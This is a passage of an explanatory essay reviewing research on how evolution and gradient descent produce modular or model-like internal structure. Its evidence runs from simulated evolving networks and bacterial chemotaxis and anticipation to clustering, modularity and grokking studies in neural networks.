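$$F(A) = F_0 - |Av - u|^2 - \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2$$

where $F_0$ is the greatest possible benefit, $u$ is the desired output and $\varepsilon$ sets a small cost for strong links.

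Suppose the inputs (1, 1) must produce the outputs (1, 1). Two matrices that do this are

$$A_{\text{modular}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{tangled}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the modular matrix, each output copies its own input, while with the tangled matrix, each output is the average of both inputs. The squared entries add up to 2 in the modular matrix and only 1 in the tangled one, so the tangled matrix has the higher fitness.

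Now suppose the goal regularly alternates between the original one and a new one, which is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The modular matrix also meets the new goal, but the tangled one outputs (0, 0). A different tangled matrix would meet the new goal but fail at the old one. Only the modular matrix meets both, so a population that faces them in turn evolves towards it.

The model also explains the increase in speed. Under the first goal alone, any matrix whose rows each add up to 1 gives the right outputs. The population soon reaches one of these matrices, but after that only the small penalty on links distinguishes between them, so the population approaches the best one at a rate of $2\varepsilon$. If the goals alternate very quickly, the rate is $2 + 2\varepsilon$, which is about 100 times as fast when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

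However, varying goals favour whatever structure solves all of them, so they produce modules only if the goals share a modular solution. If the goals are random, usually no matrix satisfies them all, and the population does badly at each. Occasionally random goals share a non-modular solution, and switching between them then leads the population to it quickly. When the goal stops changing, any modules that have evolved gradually disappear.

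The model is also simpler than the circuits because one matrix can satisfy both of the model's goals at the same time. The circuits had to keep adapting, since a single output can't be both the AND and the OR of the same inputs. It is unclear how many natural environments change in this modular way, and whether they do so often enough.

### Charging for connections

Clune and colleagues tested a possible cause of modularity that doesn't require changing goals. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals, so natural selection may favour brains with fewer and shorter connections. Some neuroscientists had suggested that modularity was a side effect of this selection.

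The researchers evolved networks for the retina task with the fixed goal of detecting an object in both halves of the retina. They ran 50 populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations with selection for performance alone, and another 50 with an added connection cost. A connection cost penalizes the number or length of links, and here it was the sum of the squared lengths of all links. Performance mattered more than this cost, which affected only a quarter of selection decisions.

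| Result | Performance only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either half" to "both halves" | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation tests began with networks that already performed perfectly, so the modular networks did not start out performing better. But the new goal used the same two sub-goals, and modular networks are well suited to that kind of change.

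To find out why selection for performance alone doesn't produce modules, Clune and colleagues compared possible networks by connection cost and modularity. There are about $10^{90}$ possible networks for this task, too many to check, so they used a search program to look for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. It found perfect networks at many combinations, including non-modular networks with high connection costs and modular ones with low connection costs. Selection for performance therefore doesn't favor modular networks, just as testing whether the grid robot moves correctly doesn't show whether it uses a table or a map.

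Connection cost favors modularity because the lowest-cost perfect networks are highly modular. Below a cost of about 125, lower-cost perfect networks tended to be more modular. Connection cost also moved populations out of high-cost regions that did not contain the best solutions, which may be why their performance improved.

Replacing the link penalty with a reward for a random number did not produce the effect, so adding a second objective was not enough to cause it. The effect did appear when the researchers penalized the number of links instead of their length, and when they shuffled the positions of the inputs. However, it appeared even on a task with no separate sub-goals, reporting whether any four pixels were on. Q on that task was lower than on the ordinary retina task but still higher than without a penalty.

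A high Q therefore doesn't prove that the parts do separate jobs. On the retina task, only 39% of the runs with a connection cost produced a pair of nodes that gave perfect answers for the left and right halves, and none of the runs without a connection cost did.

A penalty on resources can favour either separate parts or a tangle, depending on what it measures. The matrix model of Kashtan and colleagues penalises the square of each link's strength, so two links of strength 0.5 incur half the penalty of one link of strength 1, which favours a tangle. Clune and colleagues penalised each link regardless of its strength, which makes it worthwhile to remove weak links altogether.

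### How mutations change links

Mutations that multiply the strength of a link by a random number can also produce modules, even with a fixed goal and no penalty for links. In most simulations, mutations add a random number instead. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) argues that multiplying is more realistic, because genetic mutations tend to add to or subtract from the energy with which molecules bind, and the strength of binding depends exponentially on that energy.

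Suppose the strengths of two links must add up to 1. If mutations add random numbers to the strengths, the population spreads over many combinations, such as 0.4 and 0.6, but if they multiply the strengths by random numbers, it gathers where one link is near 1 and the other is near 0. This happens because multiplying changes weak links less. A 10% change alters a link of strength 1 by 0.1 but a link of strength 0.01 by only 0.001, so a link that becomes weak tends to stay weak.

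Friedlander and colleagues also studied networks with two layers of links, where each input was supposed to affect only its own output. Infinitely many non-modular networks can do this, because the second layer can undo almost any mixing of the inputs in the first. Additive mutations led to non-modular networks, while multiplicative mutations led to networks in which both layers were modular.

Multiplicative mutations produce modules only if the goal is modular. If every input has to affect every output, the network becomes sparse (many of its possible links are missing or negligible) but not modular. With three inputs and three outputs, for example, 6 of the 18 links end up close to zero, which is the most the goal allows. Selection also must not be too strict, or the population can't explore enough networks to find the modular ones.

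Clune and colleagues tried a different bias in their simulations, making mutations that removed links ten times as common as mutations that added them. This neither reduced the number of links nor produced modules. Their result may differ from Friedlander's because Friedlander's mechanism relies on weak links staying weak, and Clune's link strengths were whole numbers, so a new link could never be very weak.

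### One network with several jobs

An organism often needs the same set of genes to do different things in different parts of its body. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off until they settle into a stable pattern. They selected for one pattern for 500 generations. For the next 1,500, they selected for networks that could produce that pattern from one starting state and a second pattern from another, as cells in different organs might have to. The two patterns had five genes in the same state and the other five in opposite states.

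Modularity increased in most of the 200 populations. In one example, modularity (Q) rose from 0.18 to 0.39, and the network divided into two groups, the five genes that stayed the same and the five that changed. Links between these groups can be harmful because a changing gene may disturb one that should stay the same. When all ten genes had to change, the networks still evolved to produce both patterns, but their modularity did not increase.

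In these simulations, both patterns counted towards fitness in every generation. Modularity stayed high for at least another 10,000 generations without the goals switching. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner suggest that this explanation fits the development of the body better than modularly varying goals do, since the demands on an insect's segments probably don't keep alternating.

The modules also made some later changes easier. Networks that had already evolved three patterns acquired a fourth much faster if it recombined the states of existing modules than if it was random. The wiring of these networks is itself divided into parts, which Nayebi's theorem about separate blocks of tasks does not require.

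### Accurate or useful perception

Researchers have also used simulations to test whether natural selection favours accurate perception. An agent can hardly have a reliable world model if its senses misrepresent the world. *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) found that perceptual strategies tuned to payoff can drive accurate ones to extinction.

In the simplest game, two agents choose in turn from three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food. An agent with the "truth" strategy sees the exact amounts. An agent with the "simple" strategy sees a territory as green if the amount is above a threshold and red if it isn't, and chooses at random among the green ones. Taking in less information takes less time, so the simple agent chooses first when it meets a truth agent. Each agent also loses points for every bit of information it uses.

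The simple strategy eliminated the truth strategy for most thresholds. Much of this advantage comes from choosing first. With a threshold of 58, which is about the best, the researchers' formulas give these average payoffs before any charge for information:

| Strategy | Against a simple agent | Against a truth agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 59 | 70 |
| Truth | 55 | 63 |

The simple strategy does better against both opponents, so it would win even if gathering information carried no penalty. But its perceptions are coarse rather than false, since a green territory always has more food than a red one.

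Mark and colleagues then considered resources for which more is not always better. For example, a little dew may be more useful to a thirsty mouse than a large lake. A perceptual system tuned to payoff might show both too little and too much water as one colour, and a moderate amount as another. They found that such "interface" strategies can outcompete strategies that preserve the order of the amounts. They compare these perceptions to the icons on a computer desktop, which are useful because they hide how the computer works.

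The later paper *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* supports this view with a proof that payoffs almost never preserve the structure of the world. For example, if 11 amounts of a resource have 11 different payoffs, there are about 40 million ways to match them, and the payoff always rises with the amount in only one of them. The proof treats every possible match as equally likely, which the paper defends as the only unbiased choice. But real payoffs are often similar for similar amounts, and most of these matches lack that pattern.

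*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) objects that animals have many goals. It describes a hypothetical frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. If the frog only had to lay eggs, it could see very fresh and very salty pools as the same colour. But if it also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell these pools apart.

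Their simulated agents chose among 11 amounts of a resource but saw each amount only as one of two colours. Each agent inherited a rule that assigned a colour to each amount and couldn't change this rule when its goal changed. It always had access to the current payoffs, calculated which colour had the higher average payoff, and chose a resource of that colour. The researchers counted a rule as accurate if all the amounts shown in one colour were smaller than all those shown in the other.

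The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals. With one goal, accurate rules became the most common in only 8% of simulations, mainly when the best amounts happened to lie near one end of the scale. Accurate rules became the most common in 12% of simulations with five goals, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 goals, 82% of all agents divided the scale as evenly as possible, with five amounts in one colour and six in the other.

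These simulations are compatible with the earlier ones because the conditions differ. Gathering information reduced the fitness of Mark and colleagues' agents, while Berke and colleagues' agents knew the payoffs without any such penalty and all had the same two colours. The result also holds only if perception stays the same when goals change. If an animal could see pools differently when hungry and when laying eggs, it could use a different inaccurate rule for each goal. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that it is still controversial whether human goals alter perception in this way.

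The payoffs also favoured accuracy because they varied smoothly with the amount of the resource. Neighbouring amounts usually had similar payoffs whatever the goal, so it was useful to show them in the same colour. If each goal had assigned its payoffs to the amounts at random, grouping neighbours would have had no advantage on average, however many goals there were. As with the modular networks, having many goals helped because the goals shared a structure. The standard for accuracy was modest, since an agent could meet it by knowing only whether an amount was in the lower or upper half of the scale.

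## Evidence from living organisms

Researchers who simulate evolution choose the goals and penalties, and can watch a structure appear. Biologists usually see only the result. They can check whether an organism has a structure that theory predicts, but finding it doesn't prove that selection favoured it. The structure might be a side effect of another favoured trait, or might have spread by chance. Bacteria provide some of the clearest evidence, because their control circuits are small and they evolve fast enough for laboratory experiments.

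### How bacteria get used to a signal

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by chemotaxis, swimming towards higher concentrations of attractive chemicals. It swims for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a random direction. The cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, so it compares them over time. It tumbles less often while the concentration is rising, so it gradually moves towards higher concentrations.

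This works only if the cell gets used to the background level. If a high concentration of attractant suppressed tumbling permanently, the cell couldn't respond to a further rise. Instead, tumbling returns to its original frequency within minutes, even if the attractant stays. Biologists call this perfect adaptation. It works across a 100,000-fold range of concentrations, according to biocircuits' online textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*.

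Active receptors in the cell cause tumbling, and attractants make the receptors less active. An enzyme named CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. Suppose that CheR works at a constant rate because it always has more receptors than it can handle, and that CheB acts only on active receptors. If $m$ is the number of tags and $A$ is the receptors' activity, then

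$$\frac{dm}{dt} = V_R - V_B\,\frac{A}{K + A}$$

where $V_R$ and $V_B$ are the enzymes' maximum rates and $K$ is a constant. The number of tags stops changing only when $A = K V_R/(V_B - V_R)$, and the concentration of attractant does not appear in this expression. When attractant lowers the activity, CheB removes fewer tags, so tags accumulate until the activity is back where it was. The tags keep a running total of past errors, just as the integral controller does for a room's temperature.

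With $K = 1$, $V_R = 1$ and $V_B = 3$, the activity always returns to 0.5. Doubling the amount of CheR raises this resting value to 2, but the activity still returns to it exactly. The model therefore predicts that changing the amount of CheR will alter how often the cell normally tumbles without making adaptation less precise. If CheB also acted on inactive receptors, adaptation would be exact only if the amounts of the enzymes were finely tuned.

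Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this prediction. They engineered bacteria in which a chemical controlled the amount of CheR, then measured tumbling before and after adding a large dose of attractant. These are approximate values that biocircuits took from their graphs. Precision is the tumbling frequency before the dose divided by the frequency after adaptation:

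| CheR (normal = 1) | Tumbles per second | Minutes to adapt | Precision (perfect = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 22 | 1.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 5.7 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.98 |

Over this 15-fold range of CheR, the tumbling frequency more than tripled and the adaptation time fell by a factor of about 22, but precision showed no clear trend.

### Whether adaptation requires an integrator

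*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that the model that had predicted this result contains integral control. The paper also argued that any system needs some form of integral control to adapt perfectly despite variation in its components. This is the internal model principle applied to a constant disturbance. Quanta Magazine (2019) explains that neither proportional feedback nor feedback that responds to how fast an error is changing is enough.

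In 2009 Ma and colleagues tested which three-protein circuits adapt robustly, simulating each possible wiring with 10,000 sets of parameters. Each protein can activate, repress or ignore itself and each of the other two, which gives $3^9 = 19{,}683$ wirings. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* reports that only 395 of them adapted robustly. All 395 used either negative feedback through a buffering protein or two paths with opposing effects on the output.

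Real cells have far larger networks, which nobody could search this way. Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, proved that the same two strategies are the only ones available at any network size. Every network that adapts perfectly without fine-tuning must consist of two types of module, both of which compute an integral. An "opposer" module uses a feedback loop, while a "balancer" module splits a signal into parallel paths whose effects cancel where they meet again.

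This is unusually close to what a selection theorem should provide. It derives a conclusion about wiring from behaviour, without assuming which molecules interact or how. But it applies only if adaptation is perfect. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell. A proportional controller with a high gain can adapt near-perfectly without an integrator, and the measurements in the table are too scattered to reveal a small remaining error. The case for an integrator in *E. coli* therefore depends on the known chemistry of the tags as well as on the theorem.

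The theorem also doesn't show what selection favoured. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* treats perfect adaptation as a consequence of measuring changes in concentration reliably. If so, selection favoured cells that detected changes well, and their exact return to the old tumbling frequency was a by-product.

### Preparing for the next sugar

A bacterium's genes can also carry information about what will happen next. As *E. coli* passes through the gut, it meets the sugar lactose first and maltose later. In *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009) found that its genes' responses match this order. Lactose switches on the genes for using maltose to about 37% of their full response, but maltose doesn't switch on the genes for using lactose (Mitchell, 2009, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*,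 doctoral thesis).

The early response helps. Cells that had spent three hours with lactose grew slightly better on maltose than cells that had not. Reversing the order of the sugars gave no advantage, and neither did replacing lactose with galactose or sucrose.

However, a cell uses resources when it makes enzymes before there is anything for them to digest. Mitchell's model of this trade-off compares an anticipating cell with one that waits:

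$$\Delta F = pB - pC_1 - (1-p)C_2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that maltose follows lactose, and $B$ is the benefit of a head start. $C_1$ is the fitness lost by starting early when maltose does arrive, and $C_2$ is the fitness lost when it does not. If $B = 3$, $C_1 = 1$ and $C_2 = 2$, anticipation is worthwhile when $p$ is above one half. If maltose never follows lactose, the early response only reduces fitness, and selection should remove it.

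Mitchell tested this with bacteria that had already evolved for 500 generations on lactose without maltose. In all three lines, lactose activated the maltose genes much less than in the ancestor, although maltose itself still switched them on and the bacteria could still grow on it. Earlier exposure to lactose also no longer gave the evolved bacteria an advantage on maltose.

This is unusually direct evidence of selection, because the structure weakened after its supposed benefit disappeared. Most claims about past selection rely on a match between an organism and its present habitat. The experiment also counts against two other explanations. If the link were unavoidable given the cell's chemistry, the bacteria couldn't have weakened it while keeping their ability to use both sugars. If the link made no difference to growth, it should have lasted much longer. For example, if mutations broke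 the link in one cell per 100,000 each generation, only about 0.5% of cells would have lost it after 500 generations without selection.

The response therefore seems to be harmful when maltose never comes, so it is unlikely to persist in the wild unless it is useful there. This argument has a gap, because a mutation that improved growth on lactose might have weakened the link as a side effect. The experiment also concerns what maintains the link, not how it first arose. Mitchell tried to evolve a new link by repeatedly giving *E. coli* maltose before a heat shock. After three months, the bacteria resisted heat better but had not evolved to prepare for it. *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future*, by López García de Lomana and Baliga, describes how other researchers succeeded with yeast, which evolved to prepare for a toxin when it sensed caffeine.

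### Warmth as a sign of low oxygen

*Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie, 2008) reported a similar link a year before Mitchell's paper. When *E. coli* enters an animal's mouth, it warms up at once, and oxygen runs low later, further down the gut. When the researchers warmed the bacteria from 25°C to 37°C with plenty of oxygen present, the bacteria still turned down their genes for using oxygen, as they do when oxygen runs low. Conversely, a drop in oxygen switches on genes that protect against heat.

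The researchers then reversed the natural pattern, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming. In fewer than 100 generations, the bacteria's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions rose by more than 50%. The correlation between their genetic responses to warming and to low oxygen, measured 16 minutes after warming, fell from 0.53 to 0.19. However, the old link was harmful in the new environment, whereas Mitchell's bacteria only stopped benefiting from theirs. The result is therefore good evidence that selection can remove the link, but weaker evidence about whether the link is useful in the gut.

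An organism's habitat does not always predict its responses. In *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) studied seven nutrients that are most abundant in different parts of the gut. They found 67% of the anticipatory responses they expected. Galactose, for instance, represses the maltose genes instead of switching them on, even though it is plentiful before maltose. The researchers produced mutants with the expected response and found that these were 12% to 20% less fit than ordinary bacteria, even when maltose followed an hour later. They concluded that the harm from preparing early outweighs the benefit.

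Each of these links predicts one event from another. It contains information about the environment, but it is closer to a row in a lookup table than to the grid robot's map, because the cell can't use it to work out anything else.

### Changing habitats and modular metabolism

In simulations, modularly varying goals can produce modular networks. In 2007, Merav Parter, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon looked for the same effect in nature. They classified 117 species of bacteria by how variable their habitats were and measured the modularity of their metabolic networks, the chemical reactions by which cells process nutrients. Species from variable habitats had more modular networks.

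But these species differ in other ways too. Bacteria that live inside insect cells have a very stable habitat, and they have also lost many of their genes. In 2008 Anat Kreimer and colleagues examined more than 300 species and again found low modularity in bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells. But modularity also depended on network size and on how many genes a species had acquired from other species.

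Kazuhiro Takemoto repeated the analysis in 2013 with more complete lists of reactions and could not confirm that variable habitats increase modularity. Takemoto concluded that the earlier pattern probably arose because the older lists were missing many reactions. The study that seemed to confirm the theory in nature is therefore now weak evidence for it. Takemoto's result doesn't refute the theory, though, because the theory requires goals that share sub-goals, not just changing habitats.

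### Short wiring in nervous systems

Penalizing connections also produced modules in simulations. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the best place to look for a similar effect in nature, because biologists have mapped almost every connection between its roughly 300 neurons. Christopher Cherniak reported in 1994 that the worm's 11 main clusters of neurons lie in the order that requires the least wiring, out of about 40 million possible orders. In 2006 Beth Chen, David Hall and Dmitri Chklovskii calculated the positions of 279 individual neurons that would require the least wiring. Most of the neurons were close to these positions, but some were far away.

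However, Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag found in the same year that rearranging the worm's neurons could reduce the total length of its wiring by 48%. The worm has many long connections, which let signals cross the network in fewer steps. Selection for shorter wiring seems to compete with selection for speed or reliability.

These studies also concern where neurons should go when the connections are fixed, whereas the simulations by Clune and colleagues concerned which connections should exist. An animal's neurons could be placed to keep wiring very short even in a non-modular network, so short wiring does not by itself show that connection costs made brains modular. Connection costs also can't explain modules in bacteria in the same way, because most signalling molecules in a bacterium diffuse through the cell.

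### Seeds that wait

Organisms can anticipate a change only if something reliably warns of it. *Biological Prescience* notes that in erratic environments, organisms sometimes switch between responses at random. This is a form of bet-hedging, in which they accept a lower average return in exchange for less risk. Desert annuals, plants that live for one season, hedge by leaving some of their seeds dormant each year.

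Suppose that half of all years are wet. In a wet year each seed that germinates leaves 5 seeds, and in a dry year it leaves none. A dormant seed has a 90% chance of surviving the year. If a fraction $G$ of the seeds germinates, the long-run growth rate is

$$g(G) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(5G + 0.9(1-G)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(0.9(1-G)\big)$$

As with the Kelly criterion, the best strategy maximises the average logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In this example, the best strategy is for about 39% of the seeds to germinate, which makes the population grow by about 17% a year. A plant whose seeds all germinate has the highest average yield, 2.5 seeds per seed, but its line dies out in the first dry year. If only one year in five were dry, the best fraction would be about 76%.

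The ecologist Dan Cohen published a model of this kind in 1966. Four decades later, Lawrence Venable tested the idea with long-term records of annual plants in the Sonoran Desert. Species whose success varied more from year to year kept more of their seeds dormant, as the theory predicts. In 2014 Jennifer Gremer and Venable calculated the best germination fraction for each of 12 species. Their predictions were close to the real fractions, but only when the model included competition between crowded seedlings.

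This is a strong test because the theory predicts a quantity for each species, and the researchers measured the risks in the plants' own habitat. But it is weak evidence about internal structure, because a seed, like the bettor who always stakes a fifth, can follow a fixed rule without storing any probabilities. Selection can adjust that rule over many generations.

### Structures that selection did not favour

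Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that biologists were too quick to explain every feature as an adaptation. Their main example was the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the rounded arches that support its dome. Any dome built on rounded arches creates these spaces, though the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that the spaces might seem designed to hold them. Gould and Lewontin also complained that when one adaptive explanation failed, biologists tended to propose another without considering that the feature might not be an adaptation.

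The work on galactose comes close to this pattern, since the researchers explained the failed prediction by a disadvantage they had not included in it. They did measure the disadvantage, but only in laboratory cultures, and conditions in the gut may be different.

In 2007, Michael Lynch argued that much of the complexity of genetic networks could have arisen through mutation and chance. Chance has more influence on which variants spread when populations are small. In animals and plants, selection has little effect on a mutation that changes fitness by much less than $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the effective population size. For $N = 10{,}000$ that threshold is 0.005%, so a slightly wasteful connection between genes can spread by chance. The argument applies less to bacteria, whose populations are often thousands of times larger.

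In bacteria, many different wirings seem to work about equally well. When researchers added new connections to the genetic network of *E. coli*, about 95% of the altered bacteria did fine, according to WIRED (2008). Similarly, Tagkopoulos and colleagues found that only 11 of the 31 links were essential in a simulated network that had evolved to predict when food would arrive.

Chance can produce modules too. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews models in which genes are copied at random and the copies gradually change. The resulting networks resemble the modular protein network of yeast, even though the models include no selection for modularity. According to the review, however, most of the proteins that regulate genes in *E. coli* came from other species rather than from copying, and chance might explain how modules first appear but not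 why they persist when networks without them perform better.

Constructive neutral evolution explains how complexity that arose by chance can become permanent. For example, a gene may be duplicated, and each copy may then lose a different part of the gene's function. Neither loss does harm, because the other copy still performs that part, but the organism now needs both copies.

In 2012, Gregory Finnigan and colleagues showed how a molecular pump came to need an extra protein. Part of the pump is a ring that contains two kinds of protein in most organisms but three in fungi, where the gene for one of them duplicated. The researchers inferred the sequence of the protein as it was before the duplication, made its gene, and put it into yeast that lacked both modern copies. The yeast grew, which showed that the ancient protein could replace both modern ones. Each modern protein had lost the ability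 to fit into certain positions in the ring, so yeast now needs both. The researchers found no sign that the three-protein ring worked better.

### Telling the two apart

Deleting a gene, the most obvious test, shows only whether the organism needs that part now, not whether selection favoured the part when it appeared. Deleting either modern gene for the pump harms the yeast, but replacing both proteins with their ancestor shows that the extra protein brought no obvious benefit when it appeared. Researchers can run this second test only when they can reconstruct the ancestor.

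Researchers can also look for details that a by-product would be unlikely to have. A general stress response would probably work in both directions and react to many signals. The link from lactose to maltose works in only one direction, and two other sugars can't replace lactose. These details fit the order of events in the gut.

Biologists can also calculate what mutation would produce without selection. For modularity, the right comparison is with networks that grew by random copying, not with networks whose links are completely random. If a metabolic network is no more modular than networks grown by random copying, its modularity is not evidence that selection favoured its modules.

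The most convincing test is to remove the supposed benefit and see whether the structure disappears faster than it would by chance, while the abilities it connects remain. This is practical for bacteria that divide many times a day. To study the layout of a nervous system, biologists mostly have to compare species, and the results are harder to interpret because species share ancestors and differ in many ways at once.

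## Controlled experiments on networks trained by gradient descent

AI researchers can repeatedly retrain a small network with one condition changed, which biologists can rarely do with evolution. Several groups have varied the data, the task or a penalty on the weights, then compared the resulting networks' internal structure. The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used networks that are tiny by current standards. Work since 2025 has changed the interpretation of some of the results.

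### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary training alone produces modules. They treated a network as a set of neurons joined by links and used a standard algorithm to divide it into 12 clusters. For each cluster, they calculated the share of its neurons' link strength that leads outside the cluster, then added up the 12 shares. Before training, networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons had a total of about 10.3, so on average about 86% of a cluster's link strength led outside it.

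Training lowered this total in most cases. But any network with a few strong links and many weak ones is easier to divide, even if the strong links are in random places. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and checked whether the trained network was more clustered than its shuffled copies.

The results depended on how the researchers trained the network. Small networks that classified handwritten digits or clothing were typically more clustered than their shuffled copies if training included dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. A mid-sized image classifier was typically more clustered only if training combined dropout with pruning, which deletes the weakest links. Six large image classifiers from other groups were more clustered than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*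 (2020), found that five of ten networks trained on small colour photographs were less clustered than all their shuffled copies, and described trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan and colleagues also designed a task that should favor networks with separate parts. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In a comparison task, the two digits were always the same, and the network only had to identify the digit. Networks trained on the sums were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies, but their absolute clustering scores were no better.

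Adding a direct penalty for poor clustering made networks more clustered with little loss of accuracy. More clustered networks could therefore perform almost as well, but ordinary training did not produce them. Clune and colleagues had found the same with evolved retina networks.

### Parts that specialise but are not reused

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for parts of a network by function, because clustering the weights doesn't show what each cluster does. They froze a trained network and trained a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to delete. The mask had to preserve one skill while deleting as many weights as possible, so the remaining weights were the part responsible for that skill.

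One network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each answer. The weights for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between, so the network had partly specialised.

Another task called for the same skill twice. The network received four numbers and had to output the sum of the first pair and the sum of the second pair in separate places. An engineer would build one adder and send both pairs through it. The researchers presented the pairs one at a time, so that a single adder could have handled both, and got these results:

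| Weights kept | Accuracy on first sum | Accuracy on second sum |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for the first sum | 20% | 94% |

Guessing would score 1%, so the network had learned two almost independent adders. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step, so they could have added one pair after the other, but they separated the two sums even more sharply.

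Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing is hard to learn because the same weights have to move information around and transform it. To reuse an adder, a network must first learn to route both pairs of numbers to it, and learning a second adder may be easier. Duplication makes learning less efficient, since each adder improves only from its own examples. Modularity scores can also miss this flaw, because two adders with no links between them would score well even though a better-organised network would have only one.

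### Penalties on links and varied tasks

Penalties on connections produced modules in simulated evolution, and they can also do so under gradient descent. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave each neuron a position in space and added a penalty to the loss for each connection, equal to its length times the absolute value of its weight. During training they also swapped neurons' positions to bring strongly connected ones closer together. On simple tasks, such as formulas with independent terms, the networks separated into modules visible in a drawing of the network.

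The two matrices from the model of Kashtan and colleagues show why length matters. The modular matrix has two links of strength 1, and the tangled one has four of strength 0.5, so a penalty on strength alone would be 2 for both. Suppose instead that the penalty multiplies each link's strength by its length, and that each output sits opposite its own input, so that straight links have length 1 and diagonal ones about 1.41. The penalty is then still 2 for the modular matrix but 2.41 for the tangled one. This fits a result from Filan and colleagues, who penalised absolute strength without length and found that networks became less clustered relative to their shuffled copies.

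*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied a connection penalty to agents trained by reinforcement learning to navigate. As the penalty increased, the agents developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, with much the same structure across runs. With a still larger penalty, they used only information about the goal, and beyond a certain point their performance collapsed. Other penalties may also produce modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports modules from a penalty based on the random noise in neurons' signals.

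The evidence on modularly varying goals is less direct. The matrix model provides partial evidence, because its population moves up the slope of the fitness function just as gradient descent moves down the slope of the loss. When the goals alternate quickly, the small steps towards each goal add up to almost the same path as training on both at once. If one network can satisfy both goals, as the modular matrix can, gradient descent finds it. But the AND and OR goals of the evolved circuits are incompatible, so gradient descent that alternated quickly between them would probably settle on a compromise that met neither.

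Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, connects modularly varying goals to studies in which networks became more modular when they learned several tasks. Those networks had to be able to do all the tasks at the end of training, so they are more like the simulated genes that had to produce several patterns than the circuits whose goal kept changing. However, Filan and colleagues got ambiguous results when they trained networks on a simple mixture of two datasets. So there is some evidence that several simultaneous tasks favour modules under gradient descent, but little evidence that switching between goals has an effect of its own.

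### From memorising to computing

A network may also switch from recalling memorised answers to using a general procedure during a single training run. The usual example is grokking, which researchers at OpenAI reported in 2022. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.

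In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these experiments with division on a "clock" of 97 numbers. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. In a typical run, it answered at least 99% of the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then rose to 99% by about step 79,000.

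In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. Their transformer added numbers on a clock of 113, and they trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It represented each number as a set of angles, in the way that an hour corresponds to an angle of the clock's hand. It then used the identity

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and a similar one for the sine to combine the angles for $a$ and $b$ into the angle for $a + b$. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the wrapping-around needs no extra step. Finally, it gave each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

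$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

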